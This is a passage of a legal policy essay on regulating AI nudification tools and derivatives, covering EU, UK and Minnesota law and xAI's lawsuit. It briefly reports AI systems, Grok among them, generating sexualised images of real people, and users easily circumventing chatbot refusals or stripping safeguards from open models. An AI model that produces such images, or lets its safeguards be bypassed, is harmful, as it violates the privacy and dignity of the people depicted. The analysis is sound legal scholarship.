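American methamphetamine makers repeatedly switched to sources of ingredients that the latest law had left unregulated. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes how Congress first regulated the ingredients as bulk powder, then as certain tablets, then in products that combined them with other medicines. Some of the gaps resulted from lobbying. Frontline's *The Meth Epidemic* includes an interview with a drug-industry lobbyist about the compromise behind the first law, whose loopholes traffickers quickly exploited.

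Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of the cold medicines that methamphetamine producers had turned to. Dobkin and colleagues compared states before and after their laws took effect and estimated that the number of methamphetamine laboratories fell by 36 per cent. They found no change in consumption, price or drug arrests, probably because users could get the drug elsewhere, particularly from Mexico. The fall in laboratories was still a benefit, since making methamphetamine leaves toxic waste.

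Mississippi went further in 2010 and required a prescription. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015), in *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*, compared the state with a weighted combination of other states that had followed a similar path before the law. Over two years, police seized 766 small laboratories in Mississippi, 77 per cent fewer than the 3,403 in the comparison. The law had no detectable effect on the price of methamphetamine, which seems to have remained about as easy to buy, although people with colds had to see a doctor.

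Producers can also use chemicals that no list mentions. Some of these are designer precursors, which chemists make specifically to avoid the law and which often have no legitimate use. A list doesn't cover a designer precursor until someone adds it, whereas a rule like the general purpose criterion would cover it at once.

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, appears to follow the same pattern. Governments placed two of its precursors under international control in 2017 and three more in 2022. INCB, the United Nations body that monitors the drug treaties, reports that they added another two in 2024, along with 16 precursors of amphetamine-type drugs (INCB, 2025). The repeated additions suggest that producers kept switching to unlisted chemicals, though regulators may also have been catching up with chemicals already in use. Giommoni and colleagues found no study of fentanyl controls that met their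 standards, so the effect of these controls on deaths is unknown.

INCB has tried to get ahead of substitution by keeping a watch list of chemicals not under international control, with definitions broad enough to include close relatives of known precursors. Governments also use its online system to warn one another about planned exports. Channel Africa reports that the system handled more than 34,000 planned shipments in 2025. According to INCB, it helped stop three tons of a recently controlled fentanyl precursor in March of that year. *UN drug alert stops shipment* (Mishra, 2026) gives the potential yield as up to 1.6 billion lethal doses. That figure is a maximum, and traffickers may have found a replacement.

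Such checks are more practical when there are few suppliers. NSDPI's *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026), a study of shipments to Mexico between January 2020 and September 2025, found that suppliers of precursor chemicals were few and concentrated. Most of the chemical trade it examined was legitimate, so closing it would have done far more damage than investigating the suppliers that looked risky.

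### What could play the same role in AI

A drug maker uses up ingredients with every batch, so cutting off a supplier eventually stops production. Running a model doesn't use it up. A shop can limit a customer to a few grams of medicine a day, but limiting people to one download of a model would achieve nothing, because one copy is enough and its owner can make more. Precursor controls also work largely by raising the price of drugs, but most downloadable derivatives are free.

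Supply is concentrated in some parts of the AI industry, but this helps regulators less than the concentration of chemical suppliers did in 1995. Three accounts produced about half of the repackaged uncensored models that 10a Labs counted. If a host closed those accounts, other people could do the same work with free software. Making pseudoephedrine takes a complex industrial process, and so does making a capable base model. The few base-model developers would be the closest match for the 1995 suppliers, except that closing a developer would not remove the open-weight models it had already released. Duties on developers can therefore be most effective before a release, which is an argument for regulating at least some base models.

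Nudification services are a better match for drug laboratories because they need a continuous supply of hosting and payment processing. A law could require hosting and payment companies to check their business customers and report suspicious ones, as sellers of explosives ingredients must. Even a four-month closure of a service would be worthwhile because it might spare the people whose pictures customers would have uploaded, though some customers would go to a competitor.

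Computing power is also scarce and physical, and whoever rents it out can identify the customer. A legislature could require checks on customers who rent more than a certain amount, much as European guidance uses computing power to help decide when someone who modifies a general model takes on a developer's duties. These checks might catch a large effort to retrain a language model for hacking, but they would miss an adapter trained on images of a former classmate, which takes minutes to make on a home computer.

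Giving a model's full abilities only to vetted users resembles the European licence for stronger chemicals. In both cases, everyone can have the weaker version, and people with a good reason can apply for the stronger one.

Lists would probably work less well for models than for chemicals, because inventing a designer precursor takes a chemist, while anyone can alter a banned file slightly and post it under another name. A legislature could borrow INCB's broad definitions and make a ban on a listed derivative also cover copies, compressed versions and further fine-tunes that keep its harmful function. But the definition would have to exclude the base model and its other descendants, or a ban on one abusive adapter could cover every lawful product built on the same model.

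## European and British bans on AI tools for sexual imagery

The European Union and Britain have both banned AI tools for making CSAM or fake sexual images of real people. Neither ban lists particular tools. The European ban covers tools built to make such material and general systems with inadequate safeguards. The British offences cover only things that people make, adapt or supply for that purpose, but they carry prison sentences and deal more clearly with files such as adapters.

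### How the European ban emerged

The European Union (EU) adopted its ban in July 2026 as part of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The regulation was meant to simplify the Act and postpone some of its duties, and the European Commission's original proposal did not include a ban on nudification. The ban was added after the flood of Grok images around New Year. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, said that there "was perceived to be a lacuna in the law" on deepfakes and that the simplification package was an opportunity to address it, Euronews (2026) reported.

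Spain proposed the ban to the other governments, whose written comments appear in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to delay the rest of the package. Finland, also concerned about delay, objected to adding new prohibitions, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing laws. Ireland wanted to prohibit systems that "enable" people to generate such material, though it asked for careful drafting. Without further limits, a ban with that wording would have covered almost any capable image editor.

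The governments adopted their position on 13 March and the Parliament its own on 26 March, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). During the negotiations that followed, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued in *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief published by the Berlin human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, that the ban should apply only to systems without adequate safeguards, because no provider can guarantee that users will never get round a filter. They also wanted regulators to consider what a system does, what it is for and what data its developer trained it on. The text negotiators agreed on 7 May is close to this proposal.

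Some digital rights groups objected to how the bans were added. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* accepts that the harms are "real and severe" but criticizes legislators for putting new prohibitions into a package presented as technical simplification when the AI Act already had a process for reviewing its list of bans. Haste may help explain why the final text leaves some basic questions about model files unanswered.

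### The two conditions for providers

The regulation adds two points to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate CSAM. A new paragraph, 1a, narrows both points so that a provider breaks the law only if its system meets one of two conditions.

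The first condition is that the system's intended purpose is to produce the prohibited material. The AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including any use it specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A nudification service that advertises what it does will easily meet this condition.

The second condition applies to systems with some other purpose and has three parts. The prohibited output must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or features. Users must be able to get that output "without requiring significant technical modification". And the system must lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the output and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

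Suppose a company offers a general picture editor. If one user gets a nude image by accident and nobody can repeat it, the outcome is not reproducible. If users can regularly get nudes of real people by rewording a request, the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible, and whether the company has broken the law depends on its safeguards. If a user has to retrain the model first, the retraining is probably a significant technical modification, and the company is not responsible for the result.

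The second condition is a limited capability test. A system is not unlawful merely because it can make a fake nude. Recital 12, in the regulation's explanatory introduction, confirms that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or manipulate images.

People have described this combination in opposite ways. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) quotes Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority as saying that the measure is about a system's purpose and use, "not the technology itself". *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026), an article on a Swedish digital rights blog, calls it remarkable that the EU now regulates technology's ability to create content, not just what people may distribute. Berdaï's description fits the first condition and Alexandersson's is closer to the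 second, though a capable system with good safeguards remains lawful.

### Safeguards and open-weight models

Recital 12 lists safeguards that a provider could use, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, controlling prompts and outputs, filtering content, restricting use, detecting abuse and letting people report it. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art, account for predictable attempts to get round them, and demonstrably prevent the prohibited output or make it sufficiently unlikely. A filter that is adequate in 2026 could therefore become inadequate as better ones appear, even if the law doesn't change.

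A company that runs a model on its own servers can use everything on the list, while the developer of an open-weight model has little control after release. The recital makes some allowance for this. When someone reports misuse, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system, such as an open-source release. Presumably the developer of an open-weight model could comply by improving its next version. The ban still covers open-source developers, because the AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not apply to prohibited practices.

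The text does not define a "significant" technical modification. Loading a ready-made adapter is a difficult case, because it takes little skill but can greatly change the output. If it counts as a significant modification, the base developer is not responsible for the result, but otherwise the developer could be responsible for adapters made by strangers. The first reading seems better, because the second would make it risky to publish any image model that people can adapt.

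The European Commission published draft guidelines on 2 December 2026, the day the ban took effect, and invited comments until 8 January 2027. According to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, the guidelines explain how the bans apply and complement its earlier guidelines on prohibited practices. Such guidelines do not bind courts, though regulators will probably follow them. Providers have to obey the ban now, even though the guidelines could still change.

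### Consent and what the ban leaves out

Consent under point (ba) must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover the particular generation or manipulation, so a performer who agreed to one AI-made scene has not agreed to every later one. Under recital 12, providers of systems intended to make intimate images of real people should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate those people's consent. A service for performers who want pictures of themselves can therefore operate lawfully, but it must do more than ask customers to tick a box. Consent is irrelevant to point (bb).

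Point (ba) covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. A picture with an absurd background still counts as realistic if the face or body is believable. Cartoons, physically impossible bodies and sexual images of invented adults fall outside the ban. Virtual try-on and medical applications are lawful if they expose no intimate parts or the person has consented, and doctors may use such systems in an emergency when a patient cannot consent. Paragraph 1b also lets people edit an existing intimate picture, for instance by changing its background or brightness, if the edit does not expose more of the body or alter the sexual activity shown.

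Intimate parts are the genitals, pubic area and anus, and exposed buttocks or female breasts. Recital 12 excludes partly nude pictures that reveal none of these and show no sexual activity. Many of Grok's pictures of women in bikinis, which helped bring about the ban, would therefore fall outside it. Soares mentions fake pictures of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie, which would probably fall outside it too. Silvia Semenzin, who researches digital violence, raised the example of fake pictures of Muslim women without their hijabs, which some women would experience as a serious violation. A broader definition would protect more people, but an automatic filter could hardly tell which pictures of women with uncovered heads were violations.

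For CSAM, the ban has an exception where national law provides a "without right" defence, meaning that someone had lawful authority for what they did. Recital 13 gives the examples of authorities investigating crime and people testing whether a system complies with the ban. The second example is important because a developer may need to try to make its model produce illegal material to find out whether the safeguards work. But since the exception depends on national law, a testing team may be protected in one country and not in another.

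### Users and fines

Under the AI Act, a deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A deployer breaks the new rule only if it uses a system in order to make the prohibited material, including by getting round the safeguards of a lawful system. A photographer who edits landscapes with a badly protected tool does not break the rule, and neither does someone who generates a prohibited image by accident.

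The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity, so Alexandersson is probably wrong that a person who makes fake nudes of someone on a home computer directly breaches Article 5. National criminal law would usually apply instead to a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague for himself, and Alexandersson also expects most such cases to be handled under it.

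Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. A nudification company with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000. This lower limit makes sense for a start-up whose filter fails, but much less sense for a business whose only product is abuse. An order to leave the European market may threaten such a business more than a fine.

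### The British offences

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates two offences in England and Wales by amending the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Section 72 covers generators of child sexual abuse images, and section 99 covers generators of "purported intimate images", which are fakes that look like real intimate photographs or films. Both offences apply to a "thing", which the Act defines to include a program, information in electronic form and a service. The thing only has to facilitate creating the images, so an adapter can qualify.

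Section 72 makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The section covers prohibited drawings of children as well as images that look like photographs. It does not cover a general image model merely because an offender could misuse it, since nobody made or adapted the model for that use.

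The ban on possession lets police act against someone who has downloaded a generator but has no images, or has deleted them. The prosecution has to prove what the generator's maker made or adapted it for, but not that the person who has the file knew this. Someone accused of possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. A person who automatically compresses thousands of other people's models might rely on this defence, but not if they ignored a name that made the model's purpose obvious. There is also a defence for someone who received a generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

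Section 99 applies to making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a generator of intimate images, but not to possessing one. The maximum sentence is three years. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant made or supplied the generator to create such images. An English court can consider anything relevant, such as the training pictures, the price, or the forum where someone posted a link. By contrast, the German hacking law requires a maker's criminal aim to show in the program or its advertising.

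The section 99 offence does not require lack of consent, so it also covers a tool that makes intimate images only of willing adults. The tool's maker can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to stop people from using it without the depicted person's consent. This is stricter than the European rule because the defendant has to prove the defence, and taking some reasonable steps is not enough if others were available.

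Both sections include defences for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime or for criminal proceedings, and for the security services and Ofcom when carrying out certain functions. The first defence extends beyond the police, so a charity that analyses a generator to help catch offenders could rely on it. A developer's testing team could argue that its work also prevents crime, but neither section has a specific defence for testing. In November 2025 the British government announced a separate scheme that would let ministers authorise developers and child protection organisations to test models. This would give testers much more certainty than having to persuade a court afterwards.

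Internet companies are protected if they only carry or temporarily store users' data. A host is protected if it did not know an upload was a generator when it received it, and promptly removes it or disables access after finding out. Neither section requires a host to search for generators, so a host that never looks stays protected until someone tells it about one. If an organisation commits the offence, managers who consented to it or connived in it can also be guilty.

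Section 99 came into force on 29 June 2026. Section 72 was still not in force on 28 July, although it deals with the more serious material and carries the longer sentence.

### Three cases under both laws

Section 99 would probably apply to a hobbyist who trains an adapter to undress people in photographs and posts it for free under a name that makes its purpose obvious. The file is information in electronic form, it helps people create intimate images, and any reasonable person could see what it is for. The hobbyist would struggle to prove that they took all reasonable steps, since nobody can control what strangers do with a free download.

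The European ban is harder to apply to the adapter. It covers AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as only a component of a system until someone adds others, such as an interface. The Act also defines placing a system on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if the supplier charges nothing. A hobbyist could therefore argue that the adapter is not a system and that posting it was not commercial. Alexandersson writes that it is not obvious whether the ban covers distributing weights, but then writes that uploading such an adapter is illegal.

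Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, holds that anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, is liable for the result as a new system. AlgorithmWatch had asked for this outcome, and it makes sense when the modifier offers a working product, but it leaves unclear how a model file on its own becomes a system. If the final guidelines don't settle this, the ban will be weakest against the kind of derivative that hobbyists have uploaded most.

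It is unclear whether either law would cover an adapter that reproduces a former classmate's likeness if its sample images are all respectable portraits. An English court might conclude that a reasonable person would expect people to use it to make sexual images, or it might accept that the maker wanted portraits. If someone instead trained the adapter on images of a child's abuse, section 72 would apply once in force, even to people who had only downloaded the file.

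A website that promises to undress any woman meets the first European condition and the British test. If its operator renamed it a clothes-changing tool and forbade nudes in its terms of use, that could weaken the case on intended purpose, since the European definition relies partly on what the provider publishes. But the site would meet the second European condition if customers could still upload a photograph and get a nude. In England, a court could disregard the new name, and rules that the operator never enforced would be poor evidence that it had taken reasonable steps.

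The site's location may matter more than its name. The European ban covers foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU. The British sections expressly cover British nationals and organisations acting abroad, but not foreigners. Whether a foreign operator commits the section 99 offence may therefore depend on whether a court treats selling to a customer in England as supplying the generator there.

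Suppose a company offers a chatbot that edits pictures and advertises it only for ordinary uses. The chatbot refuses direct requests for nudes, but users easily get round the refusals. The second European condition could cover this chatbot, although the company would not necessarily have to close it. Köver explains that the ban applies to the part of the system that generates the prohibited content, so the company could switch off picture editing until it had better filters.

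Section 99 would probably not apply, because a reasonable person would not think that the company had made a general chatbot for generating intimate images. Section 72 would not cover it either. Britain would have to use another law to hold the provider responsible for weak filters.

### Vague standards and proof of consent

Providers have to judge for themselves what is "reasonable and adequate", and face a large fine if they are wrong. Alexandersson expects them to block too much, and points out that a tool can hardly detect whether the person in a picture has consented. The concern is reasonable, because the ban penalises a provider for letting through a prohibited image but not for refusing a lawful one. The provider of a general picture editor may find it simplest to block all realistic nudity, including an artist's picture of a consenting model.

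A fixed technical standard would be clearer but would soon go out of date. According to recital 14, the ban is also closely tailored, because general providers need only take reasonable measures and consensual images remain lawful. Markéta Gregorová, who worked on the law in the European Parliament, told Soares that the cost would be minimal because most providers already had protections. She may be too optimistic, since Köver notes that users can get round the filters of OpenAI and Google. If they can do so easily, those filters may not be adequate under recital 12.

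Semenzin objects to making victims prove that they did not consent. The rule for tools intended to make intimate images partly meets this objection, because the provider should be able to demonstrate consent. With a general system, the regulator mainly has to show that the safeguards are inadequate, so repeated tests may matter more than one victim's evidence. The British offence goes further, since prosecutors never have to prove a lack of consent.

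Belén Luna Sanz, a women's and digital rights advocate, thinks requiring the person shown to be identifiable creates a "significantly higher threshold" for protecting victims. This should seldom be a problem when a picture shows the victim's face, but it could be when the face is hidden and only people who know the victim would recognise the body or the room. Even then, a name posted with the picture can identify the victim.

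### Who can enforce the European ban

The Commission's AI Office and national authorities split enforcement of the ban. The AI Office supervises systems when the same company or corporate group develops both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, and the Commission has enforcement powers over systems embedded in very large online platforms. The Commission would handle Grok on X, while a national authority would usually handle an independent nudification site that uses someone else's model.

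Many of those authorities were not ready. In June 2026 only eight member states had designated an authority to supervise the AI market, according to Soares. Berdaï said that her authority could not enforce the AI Act until Luxembourg passed a national law, and named Italy and Denmark among the few countries that had. Lithuania's regulator said that the division of work with the AI Office was not yet fully defined. Germany gave the job to its Federal Network Agency later that summer, and Köver reports that the agency has received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties.

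A delay in one country need not stop all enforcement, because victims can go to court themselves and other member states can act against the same site. But the gap in national powers most affects purpose-built nudification services, which are legally the easiest targets for the ban. The Commission is in a stronger position against large companies, which it has already started questioning about the nudification apps available through their services.

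The ban does not clearly cover websites that only send visitors to a nudification tool, a gap that would remain even for a well-equipped authority. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They count 50 members as affected, 46 of them women. That count includes search results for content that may have disappeared or never existed. They found live manipulated images of only eight members, all women.

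But 22 members appeared on what the researchers call gateway sites, where a page with a politician's portrait or biography also links to a nudification tool. These sites make abuse easier without generating anything, and Shultz and colleagues want the European rules to cover them as well as the misuse of open-weight models. The British wording includes services that facilitate the creation of intimate images, so it might already cover some gateway sites, but a court would have to decide whether a portrait beside a link is enough.

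## American laws and the free-speech challenge

Minnesota's 2026 ban on nudification tools is broader than the European and British bans, because a provider can break it even if it neither built its tool for abuse nor neglected safeguards. xAI, which makes Grok, sued to stop the law, and a federal appeals court put it on hold in October 2026. Any American restriction on derivatives faces the same obstacle, the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits government restrictions on speech more strictly than European law does.

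### What Minnesota's law forbids

Three women told a Minnesota House committee in February 2026 that a man they knew had made sexual deepfakes of them. One said he had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account and had done the same to more than 80 other women. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office recounts their testimony in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Only one of 198 legislators voted against the resulting bill, HF 1606, which took effect on 1 August.

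The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users access, download or use it to "nudify" a picture or video, and from nudifying one for a user. To nudify is to alter or generate an image of an identifiable person so that it shows an intimate part the original did not, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe the part belongs to that individual. The law also prohibits anyone from advertising or promoting such a service.

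Minnesota's law takes its definition of an intimate part from the state's criminal code, where the term includes the groin, inner thigh and breast. The law could therefore cover many of the bikini pictures that fall outside the European ban. The state told the court that the law would cover a picture of a fully clothed person altered to show them in a Speedo.

The only exception is for tools that require the user's "technical skill", meaning a "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment" in controlling the output. There is no exception for general AI products, for people who consent, or for providers whose filters usually work.

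The exception makes it hard to say how the law treats downloadable derivatives. Setting up an image model and an adapter at home takes some skill, but after that the user may only have to type a request. The definition refers to skill in controlling the output, so a court might decide that setting up the software doesn't count. If it did count, Minnesota would restrict a general chatbot more tightly than an adapter trained for abuse.

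A victim can sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so ten fakes could in principle cost a company $5 million.

HF 1606 sets a capability test, because a provider's liability does not depend on what it designed or advertised its service for. The state also does not have to prove knowledge on the provider's part. The skill exception narrows the test based on how easy a tool is to use, not its purpose. A provider might argue that it does not "allow" a use it tries to block, but the state did not offer that reading when xAI complained that the law imposed liability without fault. The state replied that xAI could not ignore the natural consequences of technology it had created.

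### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the law restricts images because of their content and forbids far too many lawful ones. Its examples included a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. It also objected that the law covers pictures containing no nudity, ignores consent, and makes no exception for political, artistic or medical work.

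xAI said that it already banned nudification and that less restrictive laws dealt with the harm. It had suspended 50,000 accounts in 2026 and sent 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and there had been 244 arrests. The state cited the same figures as proof that existing laws were not stopping the abuse.

The state mainly replied that Grok's image generator is a tool and that providing a tool is conduct, which a state can regulate more freely than speech. It added that xAI could not assert the free-speech rights of users who wanted to nudify people, because xAI said it opposed what those users were doing and had sued some of them.

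The state's answers about lawful images were less convincing. It said a consenting adult could take a nude photograph instead, but that does not help a performer who wants an AI-made scene. It also said the law exempts parody because parody is not realistic enough to deceive anyone. But a viewer can believe that the bare chest in a picture is a politician's and still see that the picture is a joke.

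Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 31 July and again on 4 September. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), quotes his finding that xAI would not have waited almost three months after the governor signed the bill to act if it had "genuinely feared irreparable harm". He also found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". He did not rule on the First Amendment, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) notes.

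xAI had told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota, and *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the law led the company to change Grok there before the September ruling. The state cited xAI's ability to switch off the feature as evidence that the law did the company little harm.

The Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, sided with xAI on 2 October and put the law on hold during the appeal (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). Appeals courts normally consider who is likely to win before granting such an order, so it is a mildly good sign for xAI.

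In February, the same court had refused to block Minnesota's separate law on election deepfakes because the state legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). The US Justice Department filed in support of xAI's challenge to the nudify ban in August (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026).

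The appeal was still pending in early November, when Kosseff (2026) wrote in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* that it may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. xAI had asked the trial court to stop the state from enforcing the law against xAI, so other companies can't be sure that the appeals court's order protects them. An order against the attorney general also might not stop a victim from suing.

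### Section 230

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. HF 1606 expressly does not change that protection, and AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment claims in xAI's suit. X, however, relied on Section 230 in its challenge to the election deepfake law. A judge ruled in December 2025 that X had no standing to bring that claim, FindLaw reports.

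Section 230 would be an awkward defence for xAI because Grok generates the picture itself, although a user supplies the photograph and the request. It is a much better defence for a site that hosts other people's adapters, since the uploader made the file. A state might therefore be able to enforce a ban on derivatives against their makers but not their hosts. Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions, so Congress could write a criminal law that covered both.

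### Whether a model is speech

American courts have often treated computer code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code was speech. It still upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did when someone ran it.

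More recent rulings favour the state. The paper cites *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), in which the court compared selling tools that break copy protection to selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores. It also cites a 2026 decision, *Defense Distributed*, as holding that computer code for printing guns was not expressive.

Model weights have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than source code does. A programmer can read source code and learn from it, but a file of several billion numbers means almost nothing to a reader, and people download it to run it. A written explanation of how to train an adapter is much closer to ordinary speech, and a law that also banned such explanations would be harder to defend.

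Even if weights are not speech, the pictures and text people make with models usually are. xAI cited *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. By the same logic, a state could not avoid the First Amendment by banning the tool used to make a picture instead of the picture itself. The state answered that the newspaper was itself a speaker, whereas xAI only supplies a tool.

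How strictly a court examines the law depends on this argument. If the law regulates a tool's function regardless of content, the court applies intermediate scrutiny, and the state must show that the law serves a substantial interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary. If the law restricts speech because of its content, the court applies strict scrutiny. The state must then show that nothing less restrictive would work as well, and few laws pass that test.

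Minnesota says that HF 1606 is content-neutral because it bans a feature, regardless of who a picture shows or what its message is. This may be the weakest part of the state's case, because deciding whether a service has broken the law requires looking at what its pictures show. AEI similarly argues that a lawsuit over a chatbot restricts content, whatever lawyers call the claim, if the harm comes entirely from what the chatbot said. Minnesota also argues that its law would survive strict scrutiny.

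### Material the First Amendment does not protect

In *Giboney v. Empire Storage* (1949), the Supreme Court held that speech loses protection when it is integral to a crime. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), it held that child pornography has no protection, largely because making it requires the abuse of a child. But in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a ban on realistic images made without any real child. An adapter trained on images of a known victim's abuse is therefore easier to restrict legally than a model that produces only images of invented children, although obscenity law could still apply to many of those images.

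Fakes of real people fall between those cases. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction over a picture that put a girl's face on an adult's body. It applied strict scrutiny rather than treating the picture as automatically unprotected, because nobody had abused a child to make it. Minnesota's supreme court also applied strict scrutiny in *State v. Casillas* (2020), and upheld a law against sharing intimate pictures without consent. The attorney general cites *Casillas* as showing that such pictures have no protection, but the court upheld the law because the legislature had drafted it narrowly. The law applied only to people who shared a picture intentionally and at least should have known that the person in it did not consent, and HF 1606 has neither requirement.

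xAI's best authority on this point may be *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made it a crime for a bookseller to stock an obscene book, even if the bookseller did not know what was in it. The Supreme Court struck the rule down because booksellers would sell only books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. An AI company that faced $500,000 for each mistake would have a similar reason to block lawful pictures. The comparison isn't exact, because a company can test its filters much faster than a bookseller can read, and Minnesota imposes civil penalties, not prison.

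xAI also brought what lawyers call an overbreadth challenge, which asks a court to strike down a whole law because too many of its applications are unconstitutional. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), those applications must be substantial in number compared with the lawful ones. The state pointed out that xAI had given a few examples of protected pictures but no figures, while its own reports showed a great deal of illegal material. A ruling that HF 1606 is overbroad would therefore require the court to accept that satire, consensual images and pictures of men in swimming trunks are more than rare exceptions.

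### The federal law on publication

The Take It Down Act of May 2025 avoids most of these problems because it does not restrict tools. The act criminalizes knowingly publishing an intimate image, real or realistically faked, of an identifiable person without their consent, or threatening to do so. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a child. Since May 2026, sites where users share content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

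A person who makes a fake of a colleague and keeps it private does not break the act, and neither does the company that sold them the service. Minnesota told the court that relying on laws of this kind is like setting out buckets instead of stopping a leak. Someone has to find the picture before such a law can help, and more than half of victims do not know who made it. The comparison is fair for people who never learn that a fake exists. But the act is easier to defend because, much like the law in *Casillas*, it depends on knowledge, consent and publication.

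### San Francisco's suit under consumer law

Prosecutors can sometimes use existing laws against AI tools adapted for harm. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 heavily used nudification sites under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law covers any unlawful business practice, so the city could rely on state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material.

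By mid-2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop running such services. These are useful results for a single suit, but a site that blocks only Californians is still available to everyone else. The settlement also produced no ruling on the First Amendment. A free-speech defence was unattractive because the sites advertised that they could undress women without their knowledge, which made it hard for them to present themselves as publishers. San Francisco's method would work less well against a hobbyist who gives an adapter away, because that person may not be running a business.

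### Other states' triggers

Most other state laws that restrict tools use some form of purpose test. The Texas law mentioned earlier applies to AI systems developed or distributed with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes, so a seller could escape it by adding one genuine lawful function. In 2025, Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly possess, distribute or produce technology "specifically designed" to create AI-made CSAM. Prosecutors must prove what the tool was designed for and what the defendant knew, and the law could cover an adapter on a suspect's computer.

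California's AB 621, also from 2025, focuses on suppliers. It expands liability for people who knowingly help create or spread sexual deepfakes, and applies to companies that keep a deepfake pornography service running. A supplier that receives evidence about such a customer and does not stop serving it within 30 days is presumed to be acting knowingly. The law can therefore put pressure on a site even when its operator is anonymous or abroad.

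A separate 2025 Texas law, HB 581, requires commercial sites with tools for making sexual material to check that users are adults and to ensure that anyone whose face or body is used is an adult who has agreed. The law applies to tools based on what they can do, but a provider can comply without closing the tool.

Two bills introduced in the Minnesota Legislature in May 2026 target the person who makes the image. *HF 5114* (2026) would make it a crime to nudify an image of someone else, and *SF 5310* (2026) would punish creating, possessing or sharing such images without consent. Either bill could indirectly support a ban on nudification tools, because a state can more easily call something a tool for crime if using it is a crime.

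### Whether a narrower law would survive

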